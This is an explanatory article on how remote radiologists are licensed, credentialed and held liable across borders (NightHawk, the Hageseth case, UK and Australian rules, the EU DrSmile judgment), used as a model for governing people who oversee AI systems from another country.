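# Certifying and governing people who oversee AI from another country: the evidence from teleradiology

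## Who oversees AI from another country, and why compare them with radiologists?

An AI overseer is a person whose job is to monitor what an AI system produces or does, and to correct, override or stop it when something goes wrong. Some overseers work in one country while the system acts in another, which leaves it unclear which country should license them, who should check that they are competent, and who pays if they miss something. Medicine faced a similar problem decades earlier, when hospitals became able to send scans over a network and doctors no longer had to be near the patient to interpret them. Teleradiology is the reading of medical scans away from the site where they were taken, and a remote reader is a person who does this from another site, state or country. Regulators, hospitals and insurers have had about thirty years to work out how to treat remote readers.

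Teleradiology and overseeing AI from another country already overlap. 5C Network, a company with about 400 Indian-registered radiologists, offers British hospitals a service described in its *Reporting-support infrastructure for UK radiology*. AI-assisted software drafts a report on a scan, and a radiologist registered in India reviews the draft. A radiologist registered in the UK then amends and signs the report, and is clinically and legally responsible for it. India is about five hours ahead of Britain, so the drafts can be ready when the British working day begins.

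Driverless cars are a rather different example, because a remote assistant advises the car but does not steer or brake it. When the driving software cannot proceed, or cannot decide how to, the assistant provides guidance, an approval or a clarification, and the software continues driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, found that all seven use remote assistants and that one, Waymo, employs some of them in the Philippines.

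*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns named people to monitor an AI system and intervene, to reduce the risk of harm. Its example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report for a particular patient. Radiology offers an older example of remote expert work to compare with AI oversight, and it is also one of the fields where people now oversee AI.

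### From an American emergency room to Sydney

NightHawk Radiology Services, a company from Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, ran the best-known early overnight service. Its parent's annual report to the US securities regulator, NightHawk Radiology Holdings' *Form 10-K* for 2005, gives enough detail to follow a single case through the process:

1. A technologist at an American hospital scans the patient, usually an emergency case at night or on a weekend, and sends NightHawk an order with the relevant clinical details.
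2. The images travel over an encrypted connection to a reading centre in Sydney, Zurich or Idaho, depending on the time of day.
3. Staff at the centre check the patient's details and make sure that the full set of images has arrived. Software helps them pass the case to a radiologist with permission to read for that state and that hospital.
4. The radiologist interprets the images, dictates the findings and checks the transcript. In most cases this is a preliminary read, meaning a first interpretation that a second radiologist must review.
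5. The staff proofread the report, send it to the treating doctor and contact the hospital to confirm that it arrived. The doctor uses it to decide whether the patient needs anything done at once.
6. The next morning a local radiologist examines the same images and produces the final read. This is the official signed interpretation, for which the signer is responsible and for which the local practice bills. If the two readers disagree, the local practice can report the discrepancy to NightHawk.

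The treating doctor acts on step 4, hours before step 6. NightHawk presented the second look as a gain in quality, because two radiologists examine each set of images. That is partly right, but a correction at 9 a.m. does little for a patient who needed surgery at 3 a.m.

These steps don't require the reader to be overseas. NightHawk sent its readers abroad mainly because of the time difference. Under the usual arrangement, emergency staff might wake the on-call radiologist several times a night, and that radiologist then worked less well the next day, or not at all. Practices with night duty found it hard to recruit. NightHawk therefore hired American radiologists and moved them to cities where it is daytime during the American night. *NightHawk Radiology brings overreading from Down Under*, a March 2002 article by the trade journalist Ridley, reported that the Sydney centre drew on a pool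 of 15 radiologists, had clients in more than 20 states, and could receive a CT scan of a head in under two minutes.

A shortage of radiologists also encouraged hospitals to send scans elsewhere to be read. Between 2000 and 2003, the number of CT procedures in the United States grew by 14 per cent a year, while the number of radiologists grew by about 1.5 per cent. Cost mattered too, though more because of idle time than wages. A single practice gets few scans at night, so paying a radiologist to stay up for them is expensive, whereas a reading centre can pool the night work of hundreds of hospitals. NightHawk Radiology Holdings reported that by the end of 2005 its 47 radiologists were covering 860 hospitals, about 15 per cent of the US total. Its revenue had grown from $4.7 million in 2002 to $64.1 million.

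The split between preliminary and final reads also protected local practices' income. Earlier national reading networks had met resistance from local radiologists who feared losing their work. Ridley reported that NightHawk sold only preliminary reads and left the final read, and the fee for it, to the local practice. Later rules treat the final read as a safeguard for patients.

Many American radiologists expected a different kind of offshoring, in which doctors in India would read their scans for "pennies on the dollar". *CMS makes it specific*, an article in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, described that fear as more mythical than real at the time. Some images did go to India, but probably not many, and those were commercial or preliminary work. The people in Sydney and Zurich had American training and board certification and had moved abroad.

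The start date of NightHawk's overnight service is not quite settled. *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), places it in the early 1990s, but the company's own filing gives 2001 as the year the company was formed. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, adopted a standard for teleradiology in 1994, so the practice is older than the company.

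The practice has since spread well beyond night cover. In the RSNA article, John Slavotinek, president of the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, put the world market at about $15.5 billion in 2024. AI companies have begun to partner with teleradiology firms. *Harrison.ai partners with Apollo Radiology International to strengthen global teleradiology services* announces one such partnership. Apollo reports scans for clients in 32 countries from centres in India, the UK, the US and the United Arab Emirates.

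### Licence, credentialing, privileges and liability

Suppose a radiologist in Sydney reads a scan from a hospital in Ohio. Whether that radiologist is "qualified" has several answers, given by different bodies, though people outside medicine tend to assume there is only one.

A licence is a government's permission to practise a profession in its territory, here granted by the state of Ohio. In credentialing, the hospital or a firm checks the person's licence, training and record. Privileges are the hospital's permission for that radiologist to do specified kinds of work there, for example to interpret CT scans but not to perform biopsies. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and it determines who pays after a mistake. The other three determine who may do the work.

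A doctor can satisfy one of these and fail another. The ACR set up a task force on overseas reading in 2003, and in *Report of the ACR Task Force on International Teleradiology*, Van Moore, Allen and colleagues considered several arrangements. They accepted one in which a doctor abroad worked for a company that only reads scans, held the right state licence and had been credentialed by the hospital. They rejected the same arrangement without the credentialing. A licence is evidence that a state found someone fit to practise medicine, but it is little evidence that the person reads emergency head scans well. The task force also saw a gap between licence and liability. A doctor abroad who refuses to answer a subpoena may lose the licence and the hospital post, but neither penalty compensates the patient.

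NightHawk Radiology Holdings' radiologists held licences in an average of 34 states and privileges at an average of 415 hospitals. If those averages applied to all 47 radiologists, the company was maintaining roughly 1,600 licences and 19,500 grants of privileges. It employed more than 40 people full time to obtain and renew them, or nearly one for every radiologist. Applying the radiology model to AI oversight could require a similar ratio of administrative staff.

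### Whose rules apply

When the worker and the effect of the work are in different countries, lawmakers have three main ways to decide who governs.

A destination-country rule subjects remote workers to the law of the place where the patient is, or where the AI system has its effect. American states apply this rule to one another as well as to foreign countries, which is why a NightHawk reader needed so many licences. The rule is appealing because the people exposed to the risk live under the authority that sets the standard. Its drawback is duplication, which increases with every place a worker serves.

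Under a country-of-origin rule, by contrast, the law of the place where the provider is established governs the service, so a reading company would answer to one regulator however many countries sent it scans. That is far cheaper for the provider, but patients depend on a regulator they did not elect and may never have heard of. The rule therefore makes sense only between countries that trust each other's standards.

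A location requirement governs where a worker physically sits, regardless of the worker's credentials. A NightHawk radiologist could have the same American training, state licence and hospital privileges in Sydney as in Idaho, but Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, would not pay for a final read done in Sydney. Anyone defending a location requirement therefore needs a reason other than skill, such as the reach of the courts, data security or the protection of domestic jobs.

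Several of these rules can apply at once. Besides its American licences and privileges, NightHawk had approval from the medical boards of New South Wales and Western Australia for its international service, as Ridley noted. The rules can also leave gaps. British professional standards set a destination-country rule that anyone who reports on a UK scan must be on the UK register. 5C Network stays within this rule by classing its Indian specialists' reviews as decision support with no reporting authority, though the web page that says this ends by offering hospitals "the preliminary reads". Because the rule applies only to the person who signs the report, it doesn't cover the first person to check the AI-assisted draft, who is arguably the most important person for AI oversight.

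### How far the comparison goes

The comparison works best where an expert reviews and signs a draft made by someone or something else. Radiologists did this long before AI, with trainees' reports and overnight preliminary reads. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) drew the parallel with trainees in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a study of AI drafts of X-ray reports in live use at a 12-hospital American health system. They compared 11,980 reports that radiologists made from AI drafts with the same number of earlier reports by the same radiologists. Average documentation time fell from 189 seconds to 160. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had involved AI, rated a sample of 800 and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

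The obvious worry about such work is that radiologists will rubber-stamp drafts, signing them without a meaningful review. The edits in this study are some evidence against this. The typical radiologist's changes amounted to 31 per cent of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63 per cent for other X-rays. But these figures include rewording as well as corrections such as adding a missed fracture, so we can learn little from them about whether the radiologists noticed the drafts' clinical errors.

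A later, larger study had better results for patients. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the company Aidoc had independent specialists grade more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had used its drafting system. On CT scans, the discrepancy rate (the share of reads with which a second reader disagrees) was 2.4 per cent with the AI drafts and 4.4 per cent without them, counting only disagreements likely to matter clinically. On chest X-rays, it was 3.3 per cent with the drafts and 4.8 per cent without. Both studies measure the radiologist and the software together, so an overseer who added nothing to a very good draft would score well. This makes it hard to use the measure to certify overseers.

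The comparison is weaker outside medicine, partly because radiology is a profession. Its members hold medical degrees and can sit specialist examinations, and Van Moore and colleagues considered certification by the American Board of Radiology the most reliable guide to a reader's quality. Most AI oversight has no established profession or examination. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the role usually goes either to experts in the subject or to people trained to spot AI failures. Radiology offers a ready model only for the subject experts. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gaube and colleagues still list who is qualified to oversee AI as an open question. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistants in the United States.

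Many AI overseers also hold a different position in the process from radiologists. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "gate", who must contribute before any output takes effect, from a human "switch", who can step in but whose silence lets the system run. The radiologist who must sign a report is a gate. Many AI overseers are switches, and Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act demands this kind of oversight. A gate leaves a signed document for every case, which someone can audit later, but a switch's inaction doesn't show whether they were paying attention.

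The comparison is also less useful for AI that acts too fast for people to correct. The radiologists in the study by Huang and colleagues needed well over two minutes per X-ray, even with a draft to work from. Automatic emergency braking, an example that Baum and Laux use, is over before anyone could correct it. People can influence it only by setting limits beforehand, such as how sensitive the trigger should be. That is closer to an engineer's job than to a remote radiologist's, so experience with licensing radiologists won't show how to examine someone for it.

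## Must a remote radiologist be licensed where the patient is?

In the United States, a remote radiologist generally must be licensed in the patient's state. State law treats medicine as practised where the patient is, so a radiologist in Sydney who reads a scan of a patient in Ohio needs an Ohio licence. Australia expects much the same of doctors abroad, with an exception that may cover much of radiology. In Britain, the radiologists' professional body wants such a rule, but the law has less power over a doctor who works from another country.

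### The American rule

According to Van Moore and colleagues, states reason that a licence sets a minimum standard for everyone who diagnoses or treats their residents. If remote doctors were held to a lower standard, the quality of a patient's care would depend on where the hospital sent the scan.

In 1994 the council of the American College of Radiology endorsed efforts by state boards to require a licence of any out-of-state doctor who issues the official written interpretation of a scan. Its condition was that such laws must leave radiologists free to give a second opinion when a doctor in the state asks for one. The exception makes sense because a doctor with a local licence is already responsible for the patient.

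Under the College's teleradiology standard, adopted the same year, a doctor who gives the official interpretation should hold licences appropriate to both the place that sends the images and the place that receives them. A doctor in Idaho who reads a scan from Ohio should therefore be licensed in both states. In 2003 the College softened this to such licences "as may be required" at each end, which leaves the matter to local law. If the doctor's own country requires no licence to read foreign scans, the doctor doesn't need one there under the 2003 wording.

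Both the resolution and the standard concern the official interpretation, which is the final read. NightHawk's overnight work was mostly preliminary reads and so fell outside the wording. Van Moore and colleagues recommended that any doctor abroad who interprets scans hold a licence in the state that sends them, whether the read is preliminary or final.

The American Medical Association and the state medical associations of California, Florida and Ohio also supported requiring remote doctors to hold full licences. These groups all represent doctors who stood to lose work to outsiders, so their support is weak evidence that the rule protects patients.

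### How far California could reach a doctor in Colorado

A rule like this matters only if a state can enforce it against someone who never enters the state. *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (Kline, 2007), a California appeals court decision, addressed that question. The case involved a prescription rather than a scan, but like a remote radiologist, the doctor worked from a file about a patient he had never met.

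In June 2005 John McKay, a student living in San Mateo County, California, ordered fluoxetine (generic Prozac) from a website outside the United States. On a questionnaire, he reported moderate depression and said he was not suicidal. A company with headquarters in Florida and a server in Texas passed the questionnaire to Christian Hageseth, a doctor in Fort Collins, Colorado. Hageseth wrote the prescription and sent it back to the Texas server, and a pharmacy in Mississippi mailed the drug to McKay's address in California. Several weeks later McKay killed himself.

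California charged Hageseth with practising medicine without a California licence, a felony, and not with causing the death. The trial court set bail at $500,000. The statute applies to anyone who, without a state certificate, "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" a person.

Hageseth replied that California had no jurisdiction. He had not entered the state during these events or communicated with anyone there about the prescription. He argued that his practice of medicine began and ended when he wrote the prescription in Colorado, and that the pharmacy acted separately when it mailed the pills. California's penal code allows the state to punish a crime that begins elsewhere if the defendant "consummates" it in California, through an agent or by other means that proceed directly from him. Hageseth read this as requiring him or his agent to be in California at some point.

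Kline rejected that reading in three steps:

1. Jurisdiction is not an element of the crime, so prosecutors need to prove the facts behind it only on the balance of probabilities.
2. The penal code reflects a principle that the US Supreme Court set out in 1911. A state may punish acts done outside its borders if the person intends them to cause harm inside and they do. An older case used the example of a man in South Carolina who fires a bullet into Georgia: the law treats him as having travelled with the bullet.
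3. The harm that a licensing law aims to prevent is treatment by people whom the state has not vetted. That harm occurs where the patient is, whether or not the treatment injures anyone. Hageseth knew that the patient lived in California, so he could foresee it.

Hageseth also argued that the prosecution was unreasonable because doctors had no notice that such conduct was illegal. Kline found it implausible that a doctor would not know that states forbid unlicensed practice. According to American Medical News (2007), Hageseth's lawyer stressed that he held a Colorado licence and had held a California one many years before. The California licence was no longer current, and the state medical board's report described the Colorado one as restricted to research and independent medical examinations.

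Kline took more seriously the argument that prosecutions like this would deter few people. Online prescribers often conceal their names and locations, and identifying them is slow and expensive. But he thought denying jurisdiction would give these prescribers even more freedom.

California's supreme court declined to review the decision. In February 2009 Hageseth pleaded no contest and faced up to a year in jail, UPI (2009) reported. Because of the plea, no jury weighed the facts, so the case is a precedent about where a state can try a doctor but gives little evidence of how a jury would judge one.

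The reasoning extends easily to radiology, because the statute covers diagnosis as well as prescribing and a radiologist knows which hospital sent each scan. The main exemption is for consultation, and Kline cited it as evidence that the ruling would not stifle useful telemedicine. As the law stood in 2007, an outside practitioner could consult with a California-licensed one if the outsider did not have "ultimate authority over the care or primary diagnosis" of the patient. A final read from outside the state seems to fail that test. An overnight preliminary read is harder to classify, because a local radiologist makes the final diagnosis but a surgeon may already have acted on the preliminary read.

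A state would find it harder to enforce its law against a doctor outside the United States. The 1911 principle applies only if the state gets the person "within its power", and a doctor in Colorado is much easier to bring to a California court than one in India. The principle can cover conduct abroad. Kline drew on the case of a father whom California had convicted for keeping his children in Serbia, but that father stood trial in California. Van Moore and colleagues warned that providers abroad are, for practical purposes, outside the reach of American courts in civil and criminal matters, except where a contract provides otherwise, and even then a court may be unable to enforce it.

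A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy objected that, under the ruling, anyone who acts online would be subject to "everybody's criminal jurisdiction simultaneously". This is a fair worry about blog posts, which people can read anywhere without the author's knowledge, but less of one for radiologists, who receive each scan from a named hospital and can refuse scans from places where they hold no licence.

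### Britain: a professional standard without much law behind it

Doctors who practise in the UK must register with the General Medical Council (GMC) and hold its licence to practise. It is hard to decide whether someone who reads British scans from abroad is practising in the UK. *Remote working from overseas as a GP locum* (Townley, 2023) says the most fundamental question in cross-border telemedicine is where a remote consultation takes place.

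Official UK statements do not settle whether a radiologist abroad needs a UK licence. The General Medical Council's *Doctors working overseas* tells employers that a role based wholly outside the UK does not require one. A radiologist in Mumbai who reads scans from Manchester could plausibly claim to have such a role. The health department has also told Parliament, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that practitioners without GMC registration can "in specific contexts" legally conduct consultations with patients in the UK.

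British radiologists have complained for years that doctors abroad who treat UK patients remotely escape the regulation that applies to doctors at home. FitzGerald (2012) made this objection in *Telemedicine doctors abroad don’t have to register with the GMC*, and by 2014 the Royal College of Radiologists had taken it up. *Royal College gets tough on overseas teleradiology* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2014) reported the College's concern that overseas radiologists did not need General Medical Council (GMC) registration, a licence or revalidation, the periodic check that UK doctors must pass to keep their licences. The College also opposed the EU's country-of-origin rule, which then applied to Britain.

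The Royal College of Radiologists' 2016 guidance, *Standards for the provision of teleradiology within the United Kingdom*, says that anyone who reports on British patients' images "should" be on the General Medical Council's specialist register for clinical radiology, wherever that person works. This is stricter in one respect than the American rule, because a state licence is a general permission to practise medicine, while the British register records a radiologist's specialty. But the College describes the standards as "not regulations governing practice". It cannot prosecute anyone who ignores them, though hospitals can require registration in their contracts.

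British criminal law is also narrower than California's, which punishes unlicensed practice itself. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) lists the registration offences in a draft order that would replace most of the Medical Act 1983. They all require an intent to deceive, for example by using a protected title such as "physician" without being on the register, or by falsely claiming to be on it. An Indian radiologist who signs honestly under an Indian registration would therefore not commit them. The details could still change. The department published a revised draft on 3 December 2026, and its *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) runs until 11 February 2027.

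England regulates the company as well as the doctor. Under the Care Quality Commission's *Scope of registration*, a company that analyses and reports on scans for a hospital as a remote contractor must register with the Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England. A company outside England cannot register, so the Commission has no direct power over it. Instead, the Commission holds the registered provider that signed the contract to account, and expects that provider to have arrangements for checking quality.

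The Commission treats AI similarly. If a hospital sends images to a supplier whose software analyses them and reports the results, the supplier will probably have to register unless someone at the hospital independently reviews those results. If the hospital does its own review, the supplier is only providing a tool and does not need to register. This distinction would be hard to apply to a hospital that has a formal review process but approves the software's reports without really checking them.

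The General Medical Council's (GMC's) authority over a doctor abroad depends on whether the doctor is registered with it. A reply to FitzGerald's letter pointed out that registered doctors remain subject to GMC standards and discipline wherever they work. However, in a submission on private prescribing, the GMC acknowledged that an online provider outside the UK has no obligation to give it information, and that it has "no real mechanism to compel disclosure". The GMC could therefore strike off a registered radiologist in Bengaluru, but it might struggle to obtain the records needed to justify doing so.

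### Australia's rule and its exception

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) works with national boards that register each health profession. According to Ahpra's *Further information about telehealth and virtual care*, a practitioner registered elsewhere should register with the relevant board before providing a health service to a patient in Australia. The Medical Board of Australia's *Telehealth consultations with patients* applies this to doctors "regardless of your location". They must also meet the Board's standards on recent practice and continuing education, and hold insurance that covers their Australian patients.

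Ahpra says that someone abroad may not need registration if they give "a second opinion or advice" to an Australian-registered practitioner who manages the patient. The Medical Board of Australia's telehealth guidelines also exclude opinions that one doctor gives another. Radiologists nearly always report to another doctor, so a broad reading of "advice" would exempt most remote radiologists. Ahpra calls the exceptions to registration limited, which suggests that it does not intend this. In 1994, the ACR drew a clearer line between the official interpretation and a second opinion.

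The telehealth guidance from Ahpra and the Board addresses practitioners and, unlike England's rules, doesn't require reading companies to register. It also doesn't specify a penalty for an unregistered doctor who serves Australians from abroad. A registered doctor must meet the Board's standards and can lose the registration, so in Australia, too, the regulator has most influence over people who have chosen to comply.

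The Medical Council of New Zealand's *He Paerewa a Te Kaunihera* treats doctors abroad as practising medicine in New Zealand if they provide telehealth to patients there. These doctors should register and hold a current practising certificate.

### Is the rule worth its cost?

The best argument for licensing remote readers where the patient lives is accountability. If a reader abroad holds a local licence, the patient's regulator can at least revoke it and end the reader's access to that market. Van Moore and colleagues considered this the strongest leverage available over a provider outside the country. It works well against a full-time overnight reader whose whole income comes from American hospitals, but less well against someone who reads a few foreign scans a month and could easily find other work.

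The argument from local standards is weaker. A regulator can require everyone who serves its patients to pass the same checks, and the RCR reasonably wants radiologists abroad to undergo revalidation or something equivalent. But a general medical licence is little evidence of skill at reading scans. Being on the British specialist register is better evidence, but a radiologist who qualified for it 20 years ago may have worked mostly on breast imaging since then.

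NightHawk's experience suggests that state licences accounted for only part of the paperwork that opponents of the rule usually cite. On the rough figures in the previous section, licences made up less than 8 per cent of the permissions the company maintained, and hospital privileges made up the rest. A licence may well take more work to obtain than one hospital's approval, but abolishing state licences would still have left the company with thousands of files to renew.

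The shortage of radiologists is a more serious objection. The Royal College of Radiologists described a "major shortage" in the UK and accepted that hospitals needed teleradiology to provide a 24-hour service. Pulse's *GPs overseas could provide online consultations, says GMC* reported that the GMC has explored using doctors abroad to treat UK patients, provided that they offer the same assurance on standards. If a licensing rule keeps out competent radiologists, some patients will wait longer for a report, and the delay can harm them just as a bad reading can.

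Van Moore and colleagues considered whether the North American Free Trade Agreement might override state licensing rules for radiologists in Canada or Mexico. They thought laws older than the agreement were probably safe and later changes might not be, but they found no case that had tested this.

On balance, the rule is easier to defend as a way to hold radiologists accountable than as a test of their skill. Accountability doesn't obviously require a separate licence from every American state. Britain and Australia each register doctors nationally, so a remote reader registered in either country can serve another city there without registering again. A patient in Ohio needs a regulator in the United States that can act against the reader, but it matters much less whether that regulator is in Ohio. After *Hageseth*, a FindLaw commentator similarly argued that federal or international rules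 would probably work better than a fight over which state's law applies.

### One reader in India, four hospitals

Suppose that a radiologist in Bengaluru works for an Indian reading company. She issues preliminary reads for one hospital each in California, Ohio and Michigan, and final reports for one National Health Service trust in England. If she follows both the law and the professional standards, and no shortcut such as the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact is available to her, she needs the following:

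| Permission | Who grants it | Number | Why she needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical registration in India | Indian regulator | 1 | She works there, and the ACR standard covers the receiving end |
| Full state medical licence | California, Ohio and Michigan medical boards | 3 | State law |
| Credentialing and privileges | Each American hospital | 3 | Hospital rules and the ACR standard |
| GMC registration, with a licence to practise and a specialist register entry | GMC | 1 | RCR standards; the legal duty is unclear while she works from India |
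| Approval under the trust's own quality checks | English trust | 1 | RCR standards; the trust answers to the Care Quality Commission |

That makes nine permissions, five of them from licensing authorities. She also needs insurance that covers claims in both countries. Her employer cannot register with the Care Quality Commission, so the trust is accountable for how the service runs if it contracts directly with her employer.

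The approvals she would need to add another hospital depend on where it is. A second hospital in Ohio would require new privileges but no new licence, and a hospital in Nevada would require both. A second English trust would make its own checks, but her GMC registration would already cover the work.

Getting the licences is likely to be the hardest part. Just to register with the GMC, a doctor who trained abroad must have her qualifications verified, prove her English and, in some cases, pass a licensing assessment, according to the MDU's *GMC registration from overseas*. NightHawk's American-trained radiologists largely avoided this problem.

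The list would change with her role. According to 5C Network, she would not need GMC registration if she only drafted reports for a UK-registered radiologist to sign. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the RCR's standard that the person who interprets a scan should also issue the report, unless the signing radiologist interprets the images afresh. In America, Van Moore and colleagues wanted a state licence to be required even for preliminary reads, although she could try to rely on California's consultation exemption. If she did final reads instead, Medicare would not pay for them because she was in India.

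If she then made a serious mistake in Ohio, the Ohio board could suspend only her Ohio licence. The other four authorities would need to learn of it before they could act. Under a California rule for a similar situation, the state reports anyone from outside California who breaks its internet prescribing law to their home licensing authority.

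## Can a licence from one place count in another?

In the European Union, a doctor or dentist who is allowed to practise in one member state can treat patients in another remotely without meeting the second country's licensing rules. This is a country-of-origin rule, the opposite of the American approach. A radiologist in Munich who reads scans from a Vienna hospital would probably not need an Austrian licence, though the hospital could still make its own checks.

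The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentencia de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), the Spanish text of its judgment in case C-115/24. Lawyers call the case DrSmile, after a brand of dental aligners. The facts resemble teleradiology because a dentist scanned patients' jaws in one country and sent the images to a clinic in another, though the Court did not discuss radiology.

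### An Austrian dentist and a German clinic

Aligners are transparent mouthguards that straighten teeth. Urban Technology, a German company, promoted the DrSmile brand to Austrians through a website, where customers could book an appointment with a local partner dentist. One partner, whom the Court calls UJ, was authorised to practise in Austria and worked from her own surgery. Treatment went as follows:

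1. UJ took the patient's history, explained the treatment, scanned the jaw in 3D and did any dental work needed beforehand.
2. She sent the images and a recommendation to DZK Deutsche Zahnklinik, a company in the same group with a licence to run a dental clinic in Germany.
3. DZK supplied the aligners. It was the only party that had a treatment contract with the patient, and it paid UJ for her part.
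4. The patient regularly sent DZK photographs of their teeth through an app, so that DZK could follow their progress.

The Austrian Dental Chamber, the public body that represents the country's dentists, asked for an interim injunction to stop UJ from taking part in dentistry carried out in Austria by foreign companies that lacked Austrian authorisation. Austrian law requires dentists to practise personally and directly, and every partner in a group practice must be a dentist. DZK held a German licence, although its owners were not dentists.

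The Austrian courts disagreed about who was treating the patient. A court in Klagenfurt refused the injunction because it saw two separate contracts for care and did not think UJ was taking part in the German companies' work. An appeal court in Graz largely granted the injunction. It considered UJ to be DZK's agent, so DZK was practising dentistry in Austria without permission and UJ was helping it.

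Austria's Supreme Court thought there was one treatment contract, between the patient and DZK, but was unsure where the treatment legally took place. In January 2024 it referred a set of questions to the Court of Justice:

- Does "telemedicine" mean only the care given at a distance, or can it include a whole course of treatment with some physical examinations?
- EU law places telemedicine in the provider's country. Does it do so only for reimbursing patients, or also for deciding which country's rules the provider must follow?
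- Must a German clinic follow Austrian professional rules when it treats Austrians remotely, or when a local dentist examines them on its behalf?
- Do Austria's restrictions breach the freedom to provide services across the EU?

### Where remote treatment takes place

The answer depends mostly on Directive 2011/24/EU, the EU's law on patients' rights in cross-border healthcare. Article 3(d) defines the "Member State of treatment" as the country where the patient receives care or, for telemedicine, the country where the provider is established. Article 4 requires cross-border care to follow that country's law and its quality and safety standards. A German clinic's remote care of an Austrian patient therefore falls under German law.

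The directive does not define telemedicine, so the Court had to define it. The Court treated the telemedicine rule as an exception to the general rule and therefore read it narrowly. Under its definition, telemedicine is care that a provider in one member state gives to a patient insured in another, entirely through information and communication technology and without the patient and provider being in the same place.

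Austria and the Dental Chamber argued that this excluded DrSmile, because the essential part of the treatment happened in UJ's surgery. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It considered each piece of care separately, regardless of which was larger, because each requires its own professional skills. UJ's examination and scan were therefore in-person care governed by Austrian law, while DZK's remote care was telemedicine governed by German law, even though both were part of the same treatment.

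The European Commission pointed out that if one country's law governed the whole treatment, an Austrian dentist examining a patient in Austria might have to follow German rules on hygiene, safety and liability merely because a German clinic handled the remote part.

The Court also held that Article 3(d) applies to everything the directive regulates, which includes member states' responsibilities and cooperation between them as well as reimbursement. Telemedicine can also count as an online service, and the E-Commerce Directive (2000/31/EC) similarly puts online services under the law of the country where the provider is established, including that country's rules on qualifications and authorisation.

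That left Directive 2005/36/EC, on the recognition of professional qualifications. Under Article 5, a practitioner who travels to another member state to work there temporarily is subject to that state's disciplinary rules and to its professional rules directly linked to qualifications. Austria could have used this article to impose its rules on DZK if DZK had travelled to Austria. The Court held that it had not, because in telemedicine the service crosses the border without the patient or the provider travelling. Engaging UJ did not count as travelling either. The Court thought it artificial to treat an Austrian dentist's work in her own surgery as a German company's work on the basis of a contract between them.

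The Court did not answer the question about the freedom to provide services. Austria's restrictions did not apply to DZK's remote care, and UJ's in-person work had no cross-border element. Her work therefore remains subject to Austrian dental law, and the Austrian courts must decide whether she broke it.

The Vienna medical chamber reads the judgment broadly. Ärztekammer für Wien's *EuGH C‑115/24* (2025), its notice to members, says that anyone properly entitled to practise in their home state, for example through an entry in its medical register, need not also meet the professional rules of the patient's country for purely remote work. The chamber had little reason to exaggerate this, because its members are doctors who face the new competition.

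In the California case against Christian Hageseth, Judge Kline held that the harm of unlicensed practice occurs where the patient is. EU law instead treats remote care as happening where the provider is. This is a legal fiction, as the directive's wording more or less shows, and lawmakers chose it to make care across borders easier. Both rules are decisions about which regulator should be in charge, conveniently expressed in terms of where the diagnosis happens.

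### Does the ruling cover reading a scan?

The Court's reasoning in DrSmile probably applies to teleradiology, although a court would have to extend it. In a typical case, a technologist scans the patient in Vienna and a radiologist in Munich interprets the images. The patient must be physically present for the scan but not for the interpretation, so under DrSmile Austrian law would govern the scan and German law would govern the interpretation.

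The directive's history supports this. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on a 2008 Commission paper to work out what lawmakers meant by telemedicine. The paper's definition covers situations in which two health professionals, or a professional and a patient, are in different places. The Commission's original proposal for the directive also listed remote diagnosis and laboratory services as examples of cross-border care.

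The Court's reasoning should cover a remote radiologist whom the hospital pays, even though such a radiologist usually has no contract with the patient. One could object that the radiologist serves the hospital and not the patient, since the judgment's final definition refers to care provided "to a patient" and DZK had a direct contract with each of its patients. But the directive defines healthcare to include services that assess a patient's health, and interpreting a scan does that. The Court also held that UJ was a healthcare provider even though her patients had no contract with her and did not pay her directly.

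Another objection is that the E-Commerce Directive excludes medical advice that requires a physical examination of the patient, and a scan is arguably a physical examination. This seems weak for CT or X-ray, because someone else has finished the examination before the radiologist opens the images. It is stronger for some ultrasound work, in which the person holding the probe interprets the picture during the scan, but that person has to be in the room anyway.

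The rule applies only to providers established in an EU member state, so it does not help radiologists working from India or, since Britain left the EU, from Britain. The table applies the judgment to several people who might read a scan from a hospital in Vienna. The case was about dentistry, so everything in the table is inference.

| Who reads the scan | Whose professional rules probably apply |
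|---|---|
| A radiologist with a practice in Munich, working from there | Germany's |
| The same radiologist, working at the Vienna hospital for two weeks | Austria's disciplinary rules, and its professional rules directly linked to qualifications |
| A radiologist in Bengaluru who works for an Indian company | The EU rule does not help, so Austria can set its own terms |
| A radiologist in Bengaluru who works for a company in Dublin | Unclear |
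| A radiologist in Munich who signs drafts prepared in Bengaluru | Germany's, for the signed report |

The Dublin company is the hardest case. It could argue that only Irish law matters because it is the provider and is established in Ireland. But the Court refused to treat UJ's work as DZK's merely because of their contract. By the same logic, a contract with a Dublin company would not turn a read done in Bengaluru into Irish healthcare. The directive also defines a provider as someone who lawfully provides healthcare in a member state, which a radiologist with only an Indian registration may not do. However, the Court was discussing in-person care by a dentist inside the EU, and it might reason differently about a company whose staff all work remotely.

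The last row resembles the service that 5C Network offers British hospitals. If German law allows a radiologist to sign drafts prepared abroad, the Munich radiologist's signature brings the report within the EU rule. The person in Bengaluru would still have no EU licence, so the protection a licence gives patients depends on how carefully the signer reviews the draft.

A patient's own country also keeps some control through payment. When a patient claims back the cost of telemedicine provided from another member state, the directive lets the country that insures them apply the same conditions as it would for care at home. Those conditions must not discriminate or obstruct free movement without a good reason, such as controlling costs. This control is weaker than Medicare's refusal to pay for final reads done abroad. It is also of limited use in radiology, where a hospital usually buys the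 read and the patient makes no separate claim for it.

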